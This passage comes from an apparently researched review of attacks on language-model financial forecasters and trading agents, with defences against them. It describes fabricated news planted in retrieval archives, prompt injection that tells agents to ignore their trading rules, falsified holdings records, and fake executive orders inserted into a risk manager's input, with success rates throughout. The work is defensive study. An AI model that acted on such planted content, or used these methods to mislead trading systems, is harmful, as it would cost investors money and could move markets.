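One affected run is enough to make the average negative, while the median stays positive until the article has reached four runs. With five, the affected runs alone determine the median. The median offers less protection when the clean forecasts disagree. If five are slightly above zero and three slightly below, two affected runs are enough to change the median's sign, and one may be.

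Taking the median also reduces the effect of a true scoop. If only one genuine article reports a company's collapse, it reaches only one or two of the eight runs, and the median barely moves. Zhang and Stadie found that partitioning reduced the response to a new genuine article by about a third.

The next table compares the two checks on stock questions.

| Check | Reversal rate without / with the check | Clean decisions changed by the check | Clean decisions changed by a plain re-run |
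|---|---|---|---|
| Passage filtering | 74% / 23% | 27% | 18% |
| Partitioned retrieval | 82% / 14% | 21% | 9% |

The drop from 82% to 14% overstates the benefit of partitioning, because Zhang and Stadie gave the false article to all eight runs for the first figure and to only one run for the second. When they let the systems search for themselves on ForecastBench questions, partitioning lowered the reversal rate from 22% to 14%, but the margins of error overlap.

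Lu and Zhang tested a simpler version that makes one forecast from each retrieved article and one without any article, then takes the median. Without an attack, this method improved their small model's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, because the model no longer raised its probability with every additional article. One false article reversed 18% of the forecasts it opposed, not far above the 12% to 13% that changed in re-runs. Five false articles reversed 52%, because they often outnumbered the genuine ones.

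### Filtering and partitioning together

Attacks adapted to partitioning also work by reaching more runs, while those adapted to the filter rely on getting past the judge. Zhang and Stadie therefore combined the two checks by having each of the eight runs filter its own passages before forecasting. In this test, the systems did their own searching, and re-running them without any false article reversed 9% of forecasts.

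| Attack | Reversal rate, partitioning only | Reversal rate, partitioning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| One fabricated article | 15% | 11% |
| Four articles adapted to partitioning | 38% | 11% |
| Four articles adapted to the filter | 17% | 7% |
| Sixteen articles adapted to the filter | 26% | 18% |

With four articles, the combination kept both kinds of attack near the level of chance. Zhang and Stadie conclude that it fails against sixteen. They had decided in advance to count it as a failure if the reversal rate rose by at least ten points from its level with four articles and the margin of error excluded zero. The rate rose by 11 points (margin of error 2 to 20), to 18%. But this result comes from only 42 questions, and the difference between 18% and the 9% in re-runs could still be due to chance, so the combination had weakened with sixteen articles but had not clearly stopped working.

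Without an attack, the combined check changed 29% of decisions, while a re-run changed 9%. It discarded 39% of the genuine passages and raised the share of forecasts too small to act on from 62% to 76%. Each forecast also took 48 model calls, 40 to judge passages and eight to forecast. If each call cost no more than the 0.3 cents that Zhang and Stadie paid for a single-search forecast, the total would be at most 15 cents, so losing genuine news is probably a bigger drawback than the computing expense.

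### Why partitioning needs control of the archive

To split an archive, an operator must assign every passage to a part and make each run search only one part. A firm that stores its own news can do this, but a forecaster that uses a commercial web search service can't, because every query goes to the same index and all its agents can find the same article. The published designs of the AIA Forecaster and xAI's system don't describe any check on retrieved news.

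Lu and Zhang's version needs no such control, because it separates the articles after the search returns them. A web-based forecaster could use it, but its agents could no longer combine facts from several articles. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also proposes a defence for web search. The defence draws small samples from the search results, favouring documents with a high rank or reliability score, and combines the answers from each sample.

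Search rank may be a poor sign of whether financial news is reliable, because a false article written for one forecasting question tends to rank well. For this reason, *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a layered defence for retrieval systems, gives relevance the smallest weight in its trust score.

### Waiting for a second source

Corroboration means checking whether anyone else has independently established the claim in an article. A program has to extract the claim, search for other reports of it, group those that derive from the same original, and count the groups. Grouping is the hard part, because several outlets often publish the same text.

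*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. It compared five-word sequences and found that 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many of the originals and copies. Most pairs in a labelled sample of matches came from news agencies, papers with the same owner, or licensed content.

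They then gave language models false claims about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. For Llama 3.2, a small Meta model, the rate rose from 6% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report, so copies could raise its rate by at most 7 points. Telling the models that all the reports came from one wire story stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from accepting any of the claims, but had no significant effect on phi4 or Llama 3.2. An operator therefore can't rely on the forecasting model to discount copies and should remove them first.

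Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting claims into 15,084 real articles and showing the models only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from about 60% to 9% for plain copies, and to between 14% and 34% for reworded ones. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. The method does not detect separate outlets that agree to publish the same falsehood. The experiments used general news and mostly small, older models, so it is still unknown how much the method would reduce acceptance of true claims in financial news.

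Checking would also delay the forecast. Suppose a newspaper correctly reports at 9:00 that a regulator is investigating Northfield Motors, the invented company from earlier, and a second newsroom confirms it at 9:40. A forecaster that requires two independent reports waits 40 minutes, and the share price has probably moved by then. If it counts reprints as separate reports, it may accept the story at 9:02, when another site copies it, but it would accept a hoax just as quickly.

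A strict two-source rule would also hold back some of the most reliable news. When a company announces a takeover, many outlets reprint its press release, and removing the copies leaves one source, the company. The rule would need an exception for announcements that a provenance check confirms came from the company.

### Establishing who published an item

The simplest provenance check is a list of accepted publishers. Lu and Zhang kept only the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their archive. This made false articles from unknown sites harmless and left the clean Brier score almost unchanged. But when they put accepted publishers' names on the same articles, the attack reversed 77% of opposed forecasts, as many as without the list.

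The list failed because it relied on a label that came with the article. Dates can be just as unreliable. The articles in this archive had stated publication dates from 1995 to 2029, although the collection ended in September 2025. Lu and Zhang instead used the date the crawler collected each article. Similarly, an operator could establish the publisher by recording which web domain delivered the article or by subscribing to a feed that the publisher signs cryptographically.

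Some published tests of source-based defences assume this problem has been solved. *TriShieldRAG* gives curated sources a weight of 1, unknown ones 0.5 and documents tagged as poisoned 0.1. A real attacker would not supply that tag, and the paper notes that its protection of genuine documents works only if nobody has faked the source label. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets reliability weights by hand and tests them on 120 documents and ten queries. The method partly succeeded against hostile documents, which the paper says was expected because the experiment had labelled them as coming from unreliable sources.

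Even a perfect record of where a claim came from shows only who published it. Wang and Saxena propose that agents act only on claims signed by the company concerned, such as those with a filing number from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but add that "a signature binds origin, not truth". The false takeover offer for Avon had such a filing number. Similarly, an operator may accept a paid press-release wire as a publisher without knowing whether the wire has verified its customers.

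Requiring a company's signature would also delay bad news more than good news. A company has good reason to announce a large contract quickly, but reports of fraud, investigations and arrests often come first from journalists, regulators or short sellers. A forecaster limited to signed company statements would tend to be too optimistic until the company responded. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that genuine early rumours have no signature either, and that the infrastructure for such a system doesn't yet exist.

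### Checks that remain untested

Zhang and Stadie did not test accepting news only from listed publishers, and they point out that their attacker could use paid wires that such a list would admit. They also did not test a judge that could search for itself. Such a judge could have looked for the $2.5 billion Disney fine on the Federal Trade Commission's website, and finding no announcement there would have been a strong warning. However, the same search would also find nothing if the news were a genuine scoop from an unnamed official.

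Operators of forecasters that search the web could also isolate sources instead of passages, though this is untested. If the search service allows it, an operator could assign each publisher to a single agent, so that a story on one site reaches only that agent. Agents without the best financial news would then forecast from poorer evidence, and the loss of accuracy is unknown.

No one has measured how much genuine financial news a corroboration rule would delay or discard. Wang and Saxena describe agreement between independent feeds as a stronger version of their aggregator, but they tested only the original version, in which all the analysts received the same feed. Zhang and Stadie suggest giving less weight to events reported by a single source. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor already notes some of these events, so this rule would need no extra model calls.

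They also suggest giving an article more weight the longer it has been in the index. This would leave time for a denial to appear, and same-day articles like the one about Disney would get little weight. A one-day wait would hardly matter to someone forecasting returns over a month, but it would rule out trading on the morning's news.

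## Trading agents that act on false reports

A forecaster can correct a wrong forecast when a denial appears, but a trading agent may already have bought shares at the inflated price. Suppose a false takeover report lifts the shares of Northfield Motors, the invented company from earlier, by 6%, and an agent then buys $8,000 worth. If a denial half an hour later returns the price to its original level, the account has lost about $450, even if the agent then corrects its forecast.

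Each order also changes what the agent owns, so one mistake can affect later decisions.

The US broker Robinhood (2026) launched its service for customers' agents in May 2026. Each agent trades from a dedicated account and can use only the money deposited there, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the service covered only shares at first. It also reported that customers get a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Wang and Saxena list Interactive Brokers and Public.com as brokers that have followed.

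### Invented news and embedded instructions

Wang and Saxena compared two ways of attacking their GPT-4o-mini agent through the text it receives. One adds invented news or data. The other, usually called prompt injection, adds instructions, such as a command to ignore the trading rules. The agent's market data include several technical indicators, formulas that summarise recent price movements. Its own instructions are to trade in the direction of the trend.

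The main test paired each of 25 false texts with each of 15 US stocks and repeated every combination ten times, for 3,750 runs. Another 3,000 runs tested embedded instructions. The smaller tests described below brought the total to roughly 10,000 decisions.

| Content of the added text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One concrete event, such as an arrest | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
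| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A general claim that sentiment has shifted | 50.7% |
| All invented information | 61.7% |
| Embedded instructions | 13.8% |

The gap makes sense because a command to ignore the rules conflicts with the agent's instructions, while a report of an arrest is the kind of evidence the agent is instructed to use. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because a quarter of the embedded instructions were meant to misuse tools that this agent doesn't have. Without them, the figure for embedded instructions rises to 16.2%.

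Wang and Saxena re-ran the agent 150 times without an attack and no decision changed, so chance doesn't explain the result. They did not test whether a harmless text of the same length would change decisions, but their experiment on wording, described next, partly answers that question.

### Signs of credibility

Two of the false texts changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every repeat. One reported a chief executive's arrest and the other a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue. Wang and Saxena then varied the wording of five successful texts. Removing either the source or the urgent wording from the arrest report lowered its success rate from 100% to 0%. Saying that a report was unconfirmed reduced success by 60% to 80%, and the length of the text made little difference.

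These results come from a small test that tried each text on one stock with five repeats. One of the deleted details was a statement that the exchange had halted trading in the shares. This statement is evidence about the event as well as a sign of credibility, so an agent could reasonably give the report less weight without it.

Lu and Zhang found that the publisher's name made almost no difference to their forecasters, whereas Wang and Saxena suggest that a trading agent gives more weight to a report's source. But Lu and Zhang replaced one publisher's name with another, while Wang and Saxena removed the source altogether. A trading decision can also flip when the evidence becomes slightly weaker, while a probability would move only a little.

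Other changes in the news made less difference. Adding 240 ordinary headlines for each false one left the success rate at 100% on three stocks, but these were general market headlines and none contradicted the false report. False reports about one company rarely affected decisions about another, with an average success rate of 7%.

A separate attack system, *AutoRedTrader* (2026), includes a rewriting step that may strengthen the tone of a financial text but must keep every fact unchanged. It also revises the texts using the target agent's responses. According to Wang and Saxena, *AutoRedTrader* succeeded in 26.67% of attempts on Bitcoin data. That is well below the 62% they report for their own attack, but the two tests used different assets and texts, so we can't tell from these figures which method is stronger.

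### What the agent was about to do

Invented indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold, but only 12% when it was about to buy. Wang and Saxena argue that false indicators can create a reason to trade but can't overrule genuine indicators that already support buying. The invented indicators signalled that the price would rise, so a simpler explanation is that they gave an agent that was about to buy no reason to change its decision.

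The results for concrete events fit this explanation. Many of the events were bad news, which is a reason not to buy. They changed every decision to buy but only 69% of decisions to hold. The reversal rate used in the forecasting studies avoids this problem.

The comparison also involves different companies, so the results can't separate the effect of the planned action from that of the company. On the test date, the agent planned to buy Exxon Mobil, Devon Energy, Lumentum, Micron and SanDisk, and to hold the other ten.

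Success rates also varied widely among the stocks the agent planned to hold, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. Microsoft's genuine indicators may have been further from the agent's buying or selling threshold that day, so the difference doesn't show that Microsoft is generally safer to trade with such an agent. In a later test on another date, the agent planned to buy Amazon rather than hold it.

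The agent's instructions also affected how often false reports changed its decisions. In a test on five stocks, the reports changed 70% of decisions when the agent was told to trade aggressively and 28% when it was told to be cautious. The cautious agent ignored every false report about the three stocks it planned to hold. But for Tesla and Amazon, which it planned to buy, it was misled as easily as an agent with moderate instructions.

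### One day of decisions

The main test covers a single trading day. A second test, with 22 invented events, used the next trading day after a weekend. Repeating the same decision ten times adds little information, because the agent nearly always responds the same way. Fifteen stocks on one day are not fully independent either, since they share the same market conditions. The 62% average could therefore be quite different in a month when the agent planned to buy most of the stocks.

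The success criterion described earlier includes changes in order size, but about 95% of successes were changes of action. The criterion also counts a switch from hold to sell when the agent owns no shares. The published instructions describe selling as a way to close a holding, so this switch would have no effect on the account unless it allows short selling.

The second test is stricter because each event was meant to make the agent either buy or sell. The attack changed 543 of 990 decisions (55%), including 474 (48% of all decisions) that changed to the intended action. In another 60 cases, the agent cancelled a planned purchase after bad news but did not sell, which an attacker might also consider a success.

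A changed decision doesn't always lose money. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of trading in six stocks, with $10,000 of the customer's money and $10,000 of borrowed money. One false report raised the final balance by $30 on average if it was good news and by $125 if it was bad news. Good news repeated every day raised it by $1,309, mainly because of a $4,904 gain on Micron, while bad news repeated every day lowered it by $309. The attacker controlled the trades but not what the market did afterwards. (In the simulation, the agent's own orders didn't move prices.)

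The daily good news did make the account riskier. Its largest fall from a previous peak grew by an average of 7.9 percentage points.

### Larger and newer models

To find out whether larger models resist these attacks, Wang and Saxena tried five of the strongest texts on five stocks, with three repeats.

| Model | Concrete events | Shift in sentiment | Invented indicators | Several sources | All five texts |
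|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o, the larger version of the original model, ignored the invented indicators and the claims attributed to several sources. Wang and Saxena say it did so because it could compare them with the genuine indicators. It still acted on most reports of an arrest, which it had nothing to compare with.

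GPT-5, which reasons in intermediate steps, was misled at almost the same overall rate as GPT-4o, but by different texts. It never acted on the arrest or the resignation for the two stocks it planned to hold, but the invented indicators misled it more often than they misled either of the other models. Each figure for indicators comes from one text on five stocks, so these differences between models need a larger test.

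In the tests so far, the false text appeared after the genuine news, under a label that marked it as adversarial. Wang and Saxena describe this setup as conservative because a cautious model can discount labelled text. They then removed the label and placed the false report first among the headlines, using 12 of the most effective invented events and three stocks.

| Model | Changed with the label | Changed as an ordinary first headline |
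|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have looked immune in a test that used only labelled texts. The experiment changed the label and the position together, so it can't show which one mattered. The high rates also come from events that were selected because they had already worked on GPT-4o-mini.

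Wang and Saxena chose mostly cheap, fast models because news loses its trading value within minutes and retail customers want low costs. Speed is a weak reason, though, for an agent that makes one decision a day and could easily wait for a slower model. They tested none of the most capable models released in the summer and autumn of 2026.

### False records and accumulating errors

In addition to false news, *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of altering an agent's instructions and its records of past trades and current holdings. The tests covered two kinds of agent, each starting with $5,000 and trading about 100 US stocks in October 2025. The flexible agent chose its own tools and steps, while the fixed-sequence agent always did its analysis, then made a decision, then placed an order.

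Each experiment disturbed one component. The table shows the returns for the month, without trading costs.

| Disturbance | Flexible agent: clean / disturbed | Fixed-sequence agent: clean / disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| False news | 11.6% / 5.3% | not reported / 5.8% |
| Reversed trading instructions | 7.8% / 0.9% | 0.9% / 0.6% |
| Invented past trades | 7.8% / 1.9% | 1.0% / −0.2% |
| False current holdings | 7.8% / 9.8% | 0.9% / −61.0% |

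The false holdings did by far the most damage. The fixed-sequence agent's records always showed that it owned a certain stock, so it kept trying to sell. Suppose an agent owns ten shares and its record never changes. It sells all ten on the first day and has to borrow the ten it sells each day after that, so after five days it owes 40 shares. In the experiment, the market rose while the agent's short position grew, and the account fell to $1,929.

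A false record of the agent's holdings can cause another wrong order every time the agent checks it, whereas a false headline must first influence the model's decision. On average, the manipulated agent's positions were worth about 6.5 times the value of its account. A real broker would normally have refused further orders or closed the position long before that, so the 61% loss is an example of what can happen without ordinary account controls.

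The flexible agent had the opposite error. Its record always showed that it owned none of a certain stock, so it kept buying. Because the market rose that month, it earned more than the undisturbed agent. The same mistake would have lost money in a falling market, so the return alone is a poor measure of whether an attack worked.

The invented past trades caused a slower decline. Yan and colleagues periodically added these trades to the files in which the agents stored their positions. The agents treated them as genuine when making later decisions, so each invented trade could cause several mistakes.

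In another experiment, a fake data service quoted Microsoft at $200 and Apple at $100, about 60% below their real prices. The flexible agent bought both, then sold everything the next day when the quoted prices recovered. A day later, its report still listed the nine Apple shares it had sold. Yan and colleagues attribute the error to the model's memory, but in the published log the agent's input showed some shares remaining, so the false holding may have come from the data.

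The smaller differences in the table are hard to interpret because they come from one month, and Yan and colleagues report no repeat runs. They conclude that the fixed-sequence agent withstood false news well, since its 5.8% return was close to its clean result. But its clean returns in the other experiments were only about 1%, and there was no clean run with genuine news. The framework includes order execution as a fourth component, but the paper reports no experiment that disturbs it.

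### Are several agents safer than one?

Some trading systems divide the work among several copies of a language model, each with its own role. Wang and Saxena tested three such designs on eight stocks. They used one text for each of the five techniques and ran five repeats.

| Design | Route to the decision | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One model call | 75% |
| Sequence | News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% |
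| Hierarchy | Three analysts, then an aggregator, then trader | 9% |
| Debate | Three analysts discuss for two rounds, then trader | 74% |

The false claim appeared in the output of at least one intermediate agent in every run, whatever the design. In the hierarchy, the aggregator compared the claim with the analysts' other findings and gave the trader a cautious summary. In the debate, the analysts came to agree on the false claim, and the trader acted on their apparent consensus.

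These figures compare each design with the single agent's clean decision. When each design was compared with its own clean decisions instead, the debate did even worse, at 84%, while the hierarchy stayed at about 10%.

The hierarchy may also ignore important genuine news. Without an attack, it and the single agent each traded only one of the eight stocks. Wang and Saxena did not test how the hierarchy responds to a true report of an arrest. If it gives the trader the same cautious summary, the caution that protects it against false reports also makes it miss true ones.

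Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested four trading agent designs over 61 trading days in early 2026, after the training data for both of their models ended. The agents traded Bitcoin and the shares of Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. In one attack, the researchers replaced 10% of the news articles with false stories that favoured either buying or selling. They counted the attack as successful only if the agent's decision changed to the one the attacker wanted, and they left out days when the agent had already made that decision without the attack.

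| Design | GPT-4.1: sell / buy | Qwen3-235B: sell / buy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three analysts | 0.7% / 44.2% | 4.1% / 43.4% |
| Analysts revise each other's reports | 1.7% / 14.2% | 29.0% / 85.4% |
| Sequence | 5.2% / 41.6% | 23.2% / 77.6% |
| Three analysts report to one decision agent | 5.6% / 23.6% | 16.7% / 66.7% |

With GPT-4.1, majority voting was the safest design against attempts to cause a sale and the least safe against attempts to cause a purchase. If one analyst votes to buy and two vote to hold, a false story that changes one vote from hold to buy creates a majority for buying. At least one unaffected analyst already favoured buying on 44.6% of the eligible days, nearly the same as the attack's 44.2% success rate. When the attacker controlled the information given to two of the three analysts, the success rate rose to 68.7%.

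The high figures for Qwen are less reliable because it usually planned to buy anyway, which left only 45 to 106 eligible days out of about 300, depending on the design. An attack that gave Qwen's market analyst a different objective caused purchases on 40% of eligible days in the design with mutual revision and on 52% in the sequence. But purchases became less common overall in both designs, so the attack must have cancelled more purchases than it caused, and some of the apparent successes may have been random changes.

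Na and colleagues also ran a fuller system with analyst, researcher and trader agents, and a risk manager agent that made the final decision. False news succeeded on about 20% of eligible days. Raising the share of false articles from 10% to 80% increased the success rate for causing purchases only from 19% to 31%. Inserting fake orders from a senior executive into the risk manager's input succeeded on more than 95% of days. This shows the danger of letting one agent make the final decision with no further check, but the attack requires access to the system itself, so it isn't evidence that a public post could do the same.

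### Why the conclusions differ

Na and colleagues conclude that no design is inherently robust, while Wang and Saxena present the hierarchy as an effective defence. The closest comparison to the hierarchy is the design in which three analysts report to one decision agent. False reports of concrete events changed 12% of decisions in the hierarchy. In the three-analyst design with GPT-4.1, false news succeeded on 5.6% of days for sales and 23.6% for purchases. The hierarchy's rate falls between these two, and the disagreement comes mainly from the wider range of conditions that Na and colleagues tested.

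Wang and Saxena also gave the same false text to all three analysts, while Na and colleagues usually altered the information of only one. A debate in which every analyst starts with the same false report is a harder test than a vote in which two analysts have genuine information. In Wang and Saxena's debate, a separate trader made the final decision instead of a vote, so the 74% result is weak evidence about majority voting.

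Other differences make the percentages hard to compare. Wang and Saxena used GPT-4o-mini on one day and counted an attack as successful if it changed the agent's action in any way. Na and colleagues used larger models over three months and counted an attack only if it produced a particular action. They also tested attacks meant to cause a purchase. With GPT-4.1, these succeeded 70% of the time against a single agent and between 29% and 48% of the time against their other designs. With Qwen, the rates were 88% for the single agent and between 60% and 82% for the other designs.

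A third study, *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026), tracked how negative social media posts spread through groups of agents. The posts could greatly change the agents' conclusions and reduce returns, but some ways of arranging the agents limited the spread. The three studies suggest that several agents are often harder to mislead than one, but the number of agents doesn't reliably predict how much harder.

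An attack's success rate is also a poor guide to the losses it causes. In the backtests by Na and colleagues, the attack on the risk manager changed 97% of decisions but cost a $100,000 account an average of only $43 per attempt. Many of the changes had no effect, for example because the account was already fully invested when the decision was changed to buy.

Attacks repeated over the whole quarter did more harm. With GPT-4.1, majority voting beat owning the assets by 12.3 percentage points without an attack and by 0.3 points with false news. But without an attack, it chose to hold, rather than buy or sell, in 96% of its decisions, so its advantage probably came from keeping cash while the assets fell. An attack that caused purchases would have been less harmful in a rising market.

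### Position limits and human approval

Wang and Saxena propose requiring stronger evidence for larger orders, so that one unconfirmed report can't change the account by more than a set fraction. They describe software for testing such a rule but report no results. A position limit doesn't depend on identifying false news, so it is useful when the checks described earlier fail.

In the simulation, a false report of good news typically led the agent to buy about $16,000 of shares. If the price then fell by 5%, the loss would be $800, or 8% of the customer's own $10,000. With a $1,000 limit on each order, the loss from one false report would be $50. But 16 false reports on successive days could still build up the $16,000 position, so the operator should also limit the total held in any one stock.

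The same limit reduces gains on true reports. Suppose an unrestricted $16,000 purchase earns 1% on average after a true report and loses 5% after a false one. Trading at full size is profitable on average if fewer than one report in six is false, and in that case the $1,000 limit eliminates most of the profit. An operator could apply the limit only to trades that depend on a single unconfirmed report, but would then need a reliable way to identify them. A limit on purchases also doesn't stop a false report from making the agent sell.

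A program outside the language model should enforce these limits using the broker's records. In the experiment with false holdings, Yan and colleagues kept a separate, correct log of the trades. Comparing that log with the agent's records before each order would have revealed the error, and a ban on short selling would have stopped the sales when the agent had no shares left. Checking quoted prices against the broker's would also have exposed the false $200 price for Microsoft.

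A limit on the number of orders could catch some other failures. Reversing the flexible agent's trading instructions increased its trades from 47 to 391 in the month, or from about two to 17 per trading day. An alert at five or ten trades a day would have caught this without examining the reasons for the trades, though a legitimately busy day could also trigger it.

Human approval adds another check. Robinhood's product page *Put institutional power to work* says that customers can review each trade before the agent places it, and that this setting is on by default. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent may also trade without the customer's direct input on each transaction, so the protection depends partly on whether customers leave this setting on.

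None of these experiments measured how well human approval works. A customer who receives only the agent's summary of a false report may find it just as convincing as the agent did. The approval request should therefore show the original source, any other reports of the event, and how much the order would change the account. A customer can manage two reviews a day, but one who receives 20 may start approving orders without checking them. Requiring approval only for unusually large orders would reduce the work and delay fewer trades based on genuine news.

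Limits on individual accounts also don't control the combined effect of many agents. Wang and Saxena warn that agents using similar models and the same news could all trade in the same direction within seconds. If 10,000 of them each bought $16,000 of one stock, they would spend $160 million. A $1,000 limit on each account would reduce this to $10 million, which could still move the price of a small company's shares. A broker can see these combined orders, which individual customers can't, and could pause them until someone has checked the news.

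## Backtests in which the model already knows the outcome

Much of the published evidence that clean forecasts are any good comes from backtests. The FinLlama simulation, for example, ended in June 2021, two years before Meta released the underlying model, Llama 2. Llama 2's training text therefore probably included many later articles about how the shares in the simulation had performed.

A model trained on later news coverage may rate a 2015 headline as good news partly because the price rose afterward, which no trader could have known at the time. Ordinary look-ahead bias occurs when a researcher accidentally puts a later figure into the test data. This kind is harder to find because the headline in the prompt does date from 2015, and the later information is in the model's parameters.

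On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. If this model were given the Kodak headline in a backtest and answered "good news", nobody could tell whether it had interpreted the headline or remembered the price rise.

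### What GPT-4o could recall

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o whose knowledge cutoff was October 2023. They asked the model for economic and market figures by name and date, with no other information. In a separate test, they showed it one day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*, about nine on average, and asked when they had appeared.

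| Question | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 closing level, average error | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Dow Jones closing level, average error | 0.5% | 13.0% |
| Nasdaq closing level, average error | 1.8% | 20.5% |
| S&P 500, correct direction of the daily change | 81% | 46% |
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation, average error | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
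| GDP growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Headlines, correct month and year | 90% | 21% |
| Headlines, correct exact date | 47% | 8% |

The errors in index levels after the cutoff were large mostly because the market had risen and the model's answers had not. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave the model the S&P 500's level on the previous two days, the error after the cutoff fell to 0.64%, close to the 0.50% before it. The model still predicted the direction correctly 81% of the time before the cutoff and only 54% after. A small error in a price level is therefore poor evidence of either memory or skill, because anyone who repeats yesterday's price will be nearly right.

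The 8% rate of exact dates after the cutoff is too high for guessing, since the headlines came from hundreds of possible days. Some headlines may reveal their date, for instance by reporting an election result, or the training data may include some text from after the cutoff. A careful researcher would treat a published cutoff as approximate and start the test a few months after it.

Recall was much better for large companies. Over roughly the ten years before the cutoff, GPT-4o's average error on month-end share prices was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest. It got the direction of the monthly change right 80% of the time for the largest fifth and 49% for the smallest. The risk that the model already knows the outcome is therefore greatest in backtests on large US companies in recent years.

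There were exceptions, such as an average error of 36% for Apple, compared with 0.4% for Meta. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that the training data contain less about Apple's older prices. Another possible reason is that Apple has split its shares several times. Many websites adjust old prices downwards after a split, which could explain why nearly all the error came from answers that were too low. If the model was giving adjusted prices, the 36% error understates how well it recalls Apple's price history.

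Only some uses of a language model have this problem. Extracting a reported profit figure from a 2007 filing should give the same answer whether or not the model's training data cover 2008. But the training data may affect whether the model judges a 2007 article about house prices to be optimistic, because a model trained on accounts of the financial crisis may treat the same words as a warning. Most systems in this field depend on sentiment, so they can have this problem.

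### Instructions to ignore later events

Some researchers add an instruction such as "use only data before 2010" to the prompt. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this on quarterly US GDP growth, putting the instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's message, or both. The table covers quarters from 2011 to 2023, all within the training data.

| Place of the instruction | Quarters answered | Refusals | Correct on whether growth exceeded 2.5% |
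|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| User's message only | 18 | 32 | 67% |
| Both | 13 | 38 | 69% |

The paper's introduction gives only the 98% and compares it with 40% for quarters after the real cutoff. The full results are more mixed, because the model mostly refused to answer when the user's message contained the restriction. The 40% is also weak evidence, because it comes from only six quarters and the model got the direction of the change right in all of them.

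A test on daily S&P 500 levels used far more data. For dates before its training cutoff, the model predicted the index's direction correctly 81% of the time, and 70% when told not to use any knowledge from after the previous day. With the same instruction, its accuracy was 42% for dates after the cutoff, so the instruction removed only part of the advantage of having seen the outcomes.

Even a large drop in accuracy would not prove that an instruction had worked. Suppose a model told to ignore everything after 2010 gives a wrong growth figure for 2014. It may have made a forecast using only information up to 2010, or it may have imitated a wrong answer that a forecaster in 2010 would plausibly have given. A correct figure is equally ambiguous. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the model's answers contain no information about what it would have forecast if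 its training had ended in 2010.

This strong result holds only if researchers make no further assumptions. They can still learn something from the answers if they can measure how much a model remembers about each event and assume that this measure is unrelated to other causes of accurate forecasts.

### Hiding the company's name

Another common remedy is to remove names, dates and other clues from the text, so that the model can't connect it to a remembered outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this on the opening statements of companies' quarterly earnings calls, replacing names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders. GPT-4o still identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. It identified the company in 66% of calls by large companies, 41% by medium-sized ones and 31% by small ones.

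The model identified companies less often from short texts. Given a single masked headline, it identified 7.5% of the companies in the largest tenth, compared with 1.4% from random guessing. But given at least ten masked headlines about one company from the same month, it identified the seven largest technology companies 70% of the time.

To remember what a company's shares did next, a model has to identify the date as well as the company. The model placed 93% of Apple's calls in the right quarter, but only 1% of Microsoft's and 2% of Meta's. In the test with groups of headlines, it recognised companies slightly more often in headlines from after the cutoff (29%) than in those from before it (21%). It could not have memorised the later headlines, so it was presumably using general knowledge of what each company does, which a human analyst working at the time would also have had.

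Masking may therefore remove more look-ahead bias than the recognition rates suggest, but it probably doesn't remove all of it. A model that recognises Microsoft and dates the call to roughly the right year may still benefit from remembering that the company did well in that period. These tests measured only recognition, so they don't show how much such memories help the model's forecasts.

### When knowledge makes the forecast worse

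In an earlier study of GPT-3.5, removing company names improved the simulated trading results. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, asked the model whether each headline was good or bad for the company's shares. They then replaced the names of the company and of products such as "Xbox" with "Blahblahblah" and asked again. A simulated portfolio bought shares with good news and sold short those with bad news, holding each position for at most a day.

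| Headlines | Period | Average daily return, original | Average daily return, anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | Training period, 2015 to September 2021 | 0.25% | 0.31% |
| Thomson Reuters, S&P 500 companies | Training period, 2015 to September 2021 | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| Collected from the web | October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.16% | 0.11% |
| Thomson Reuters, S&P 500 companies | October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.06% | 0.12% |

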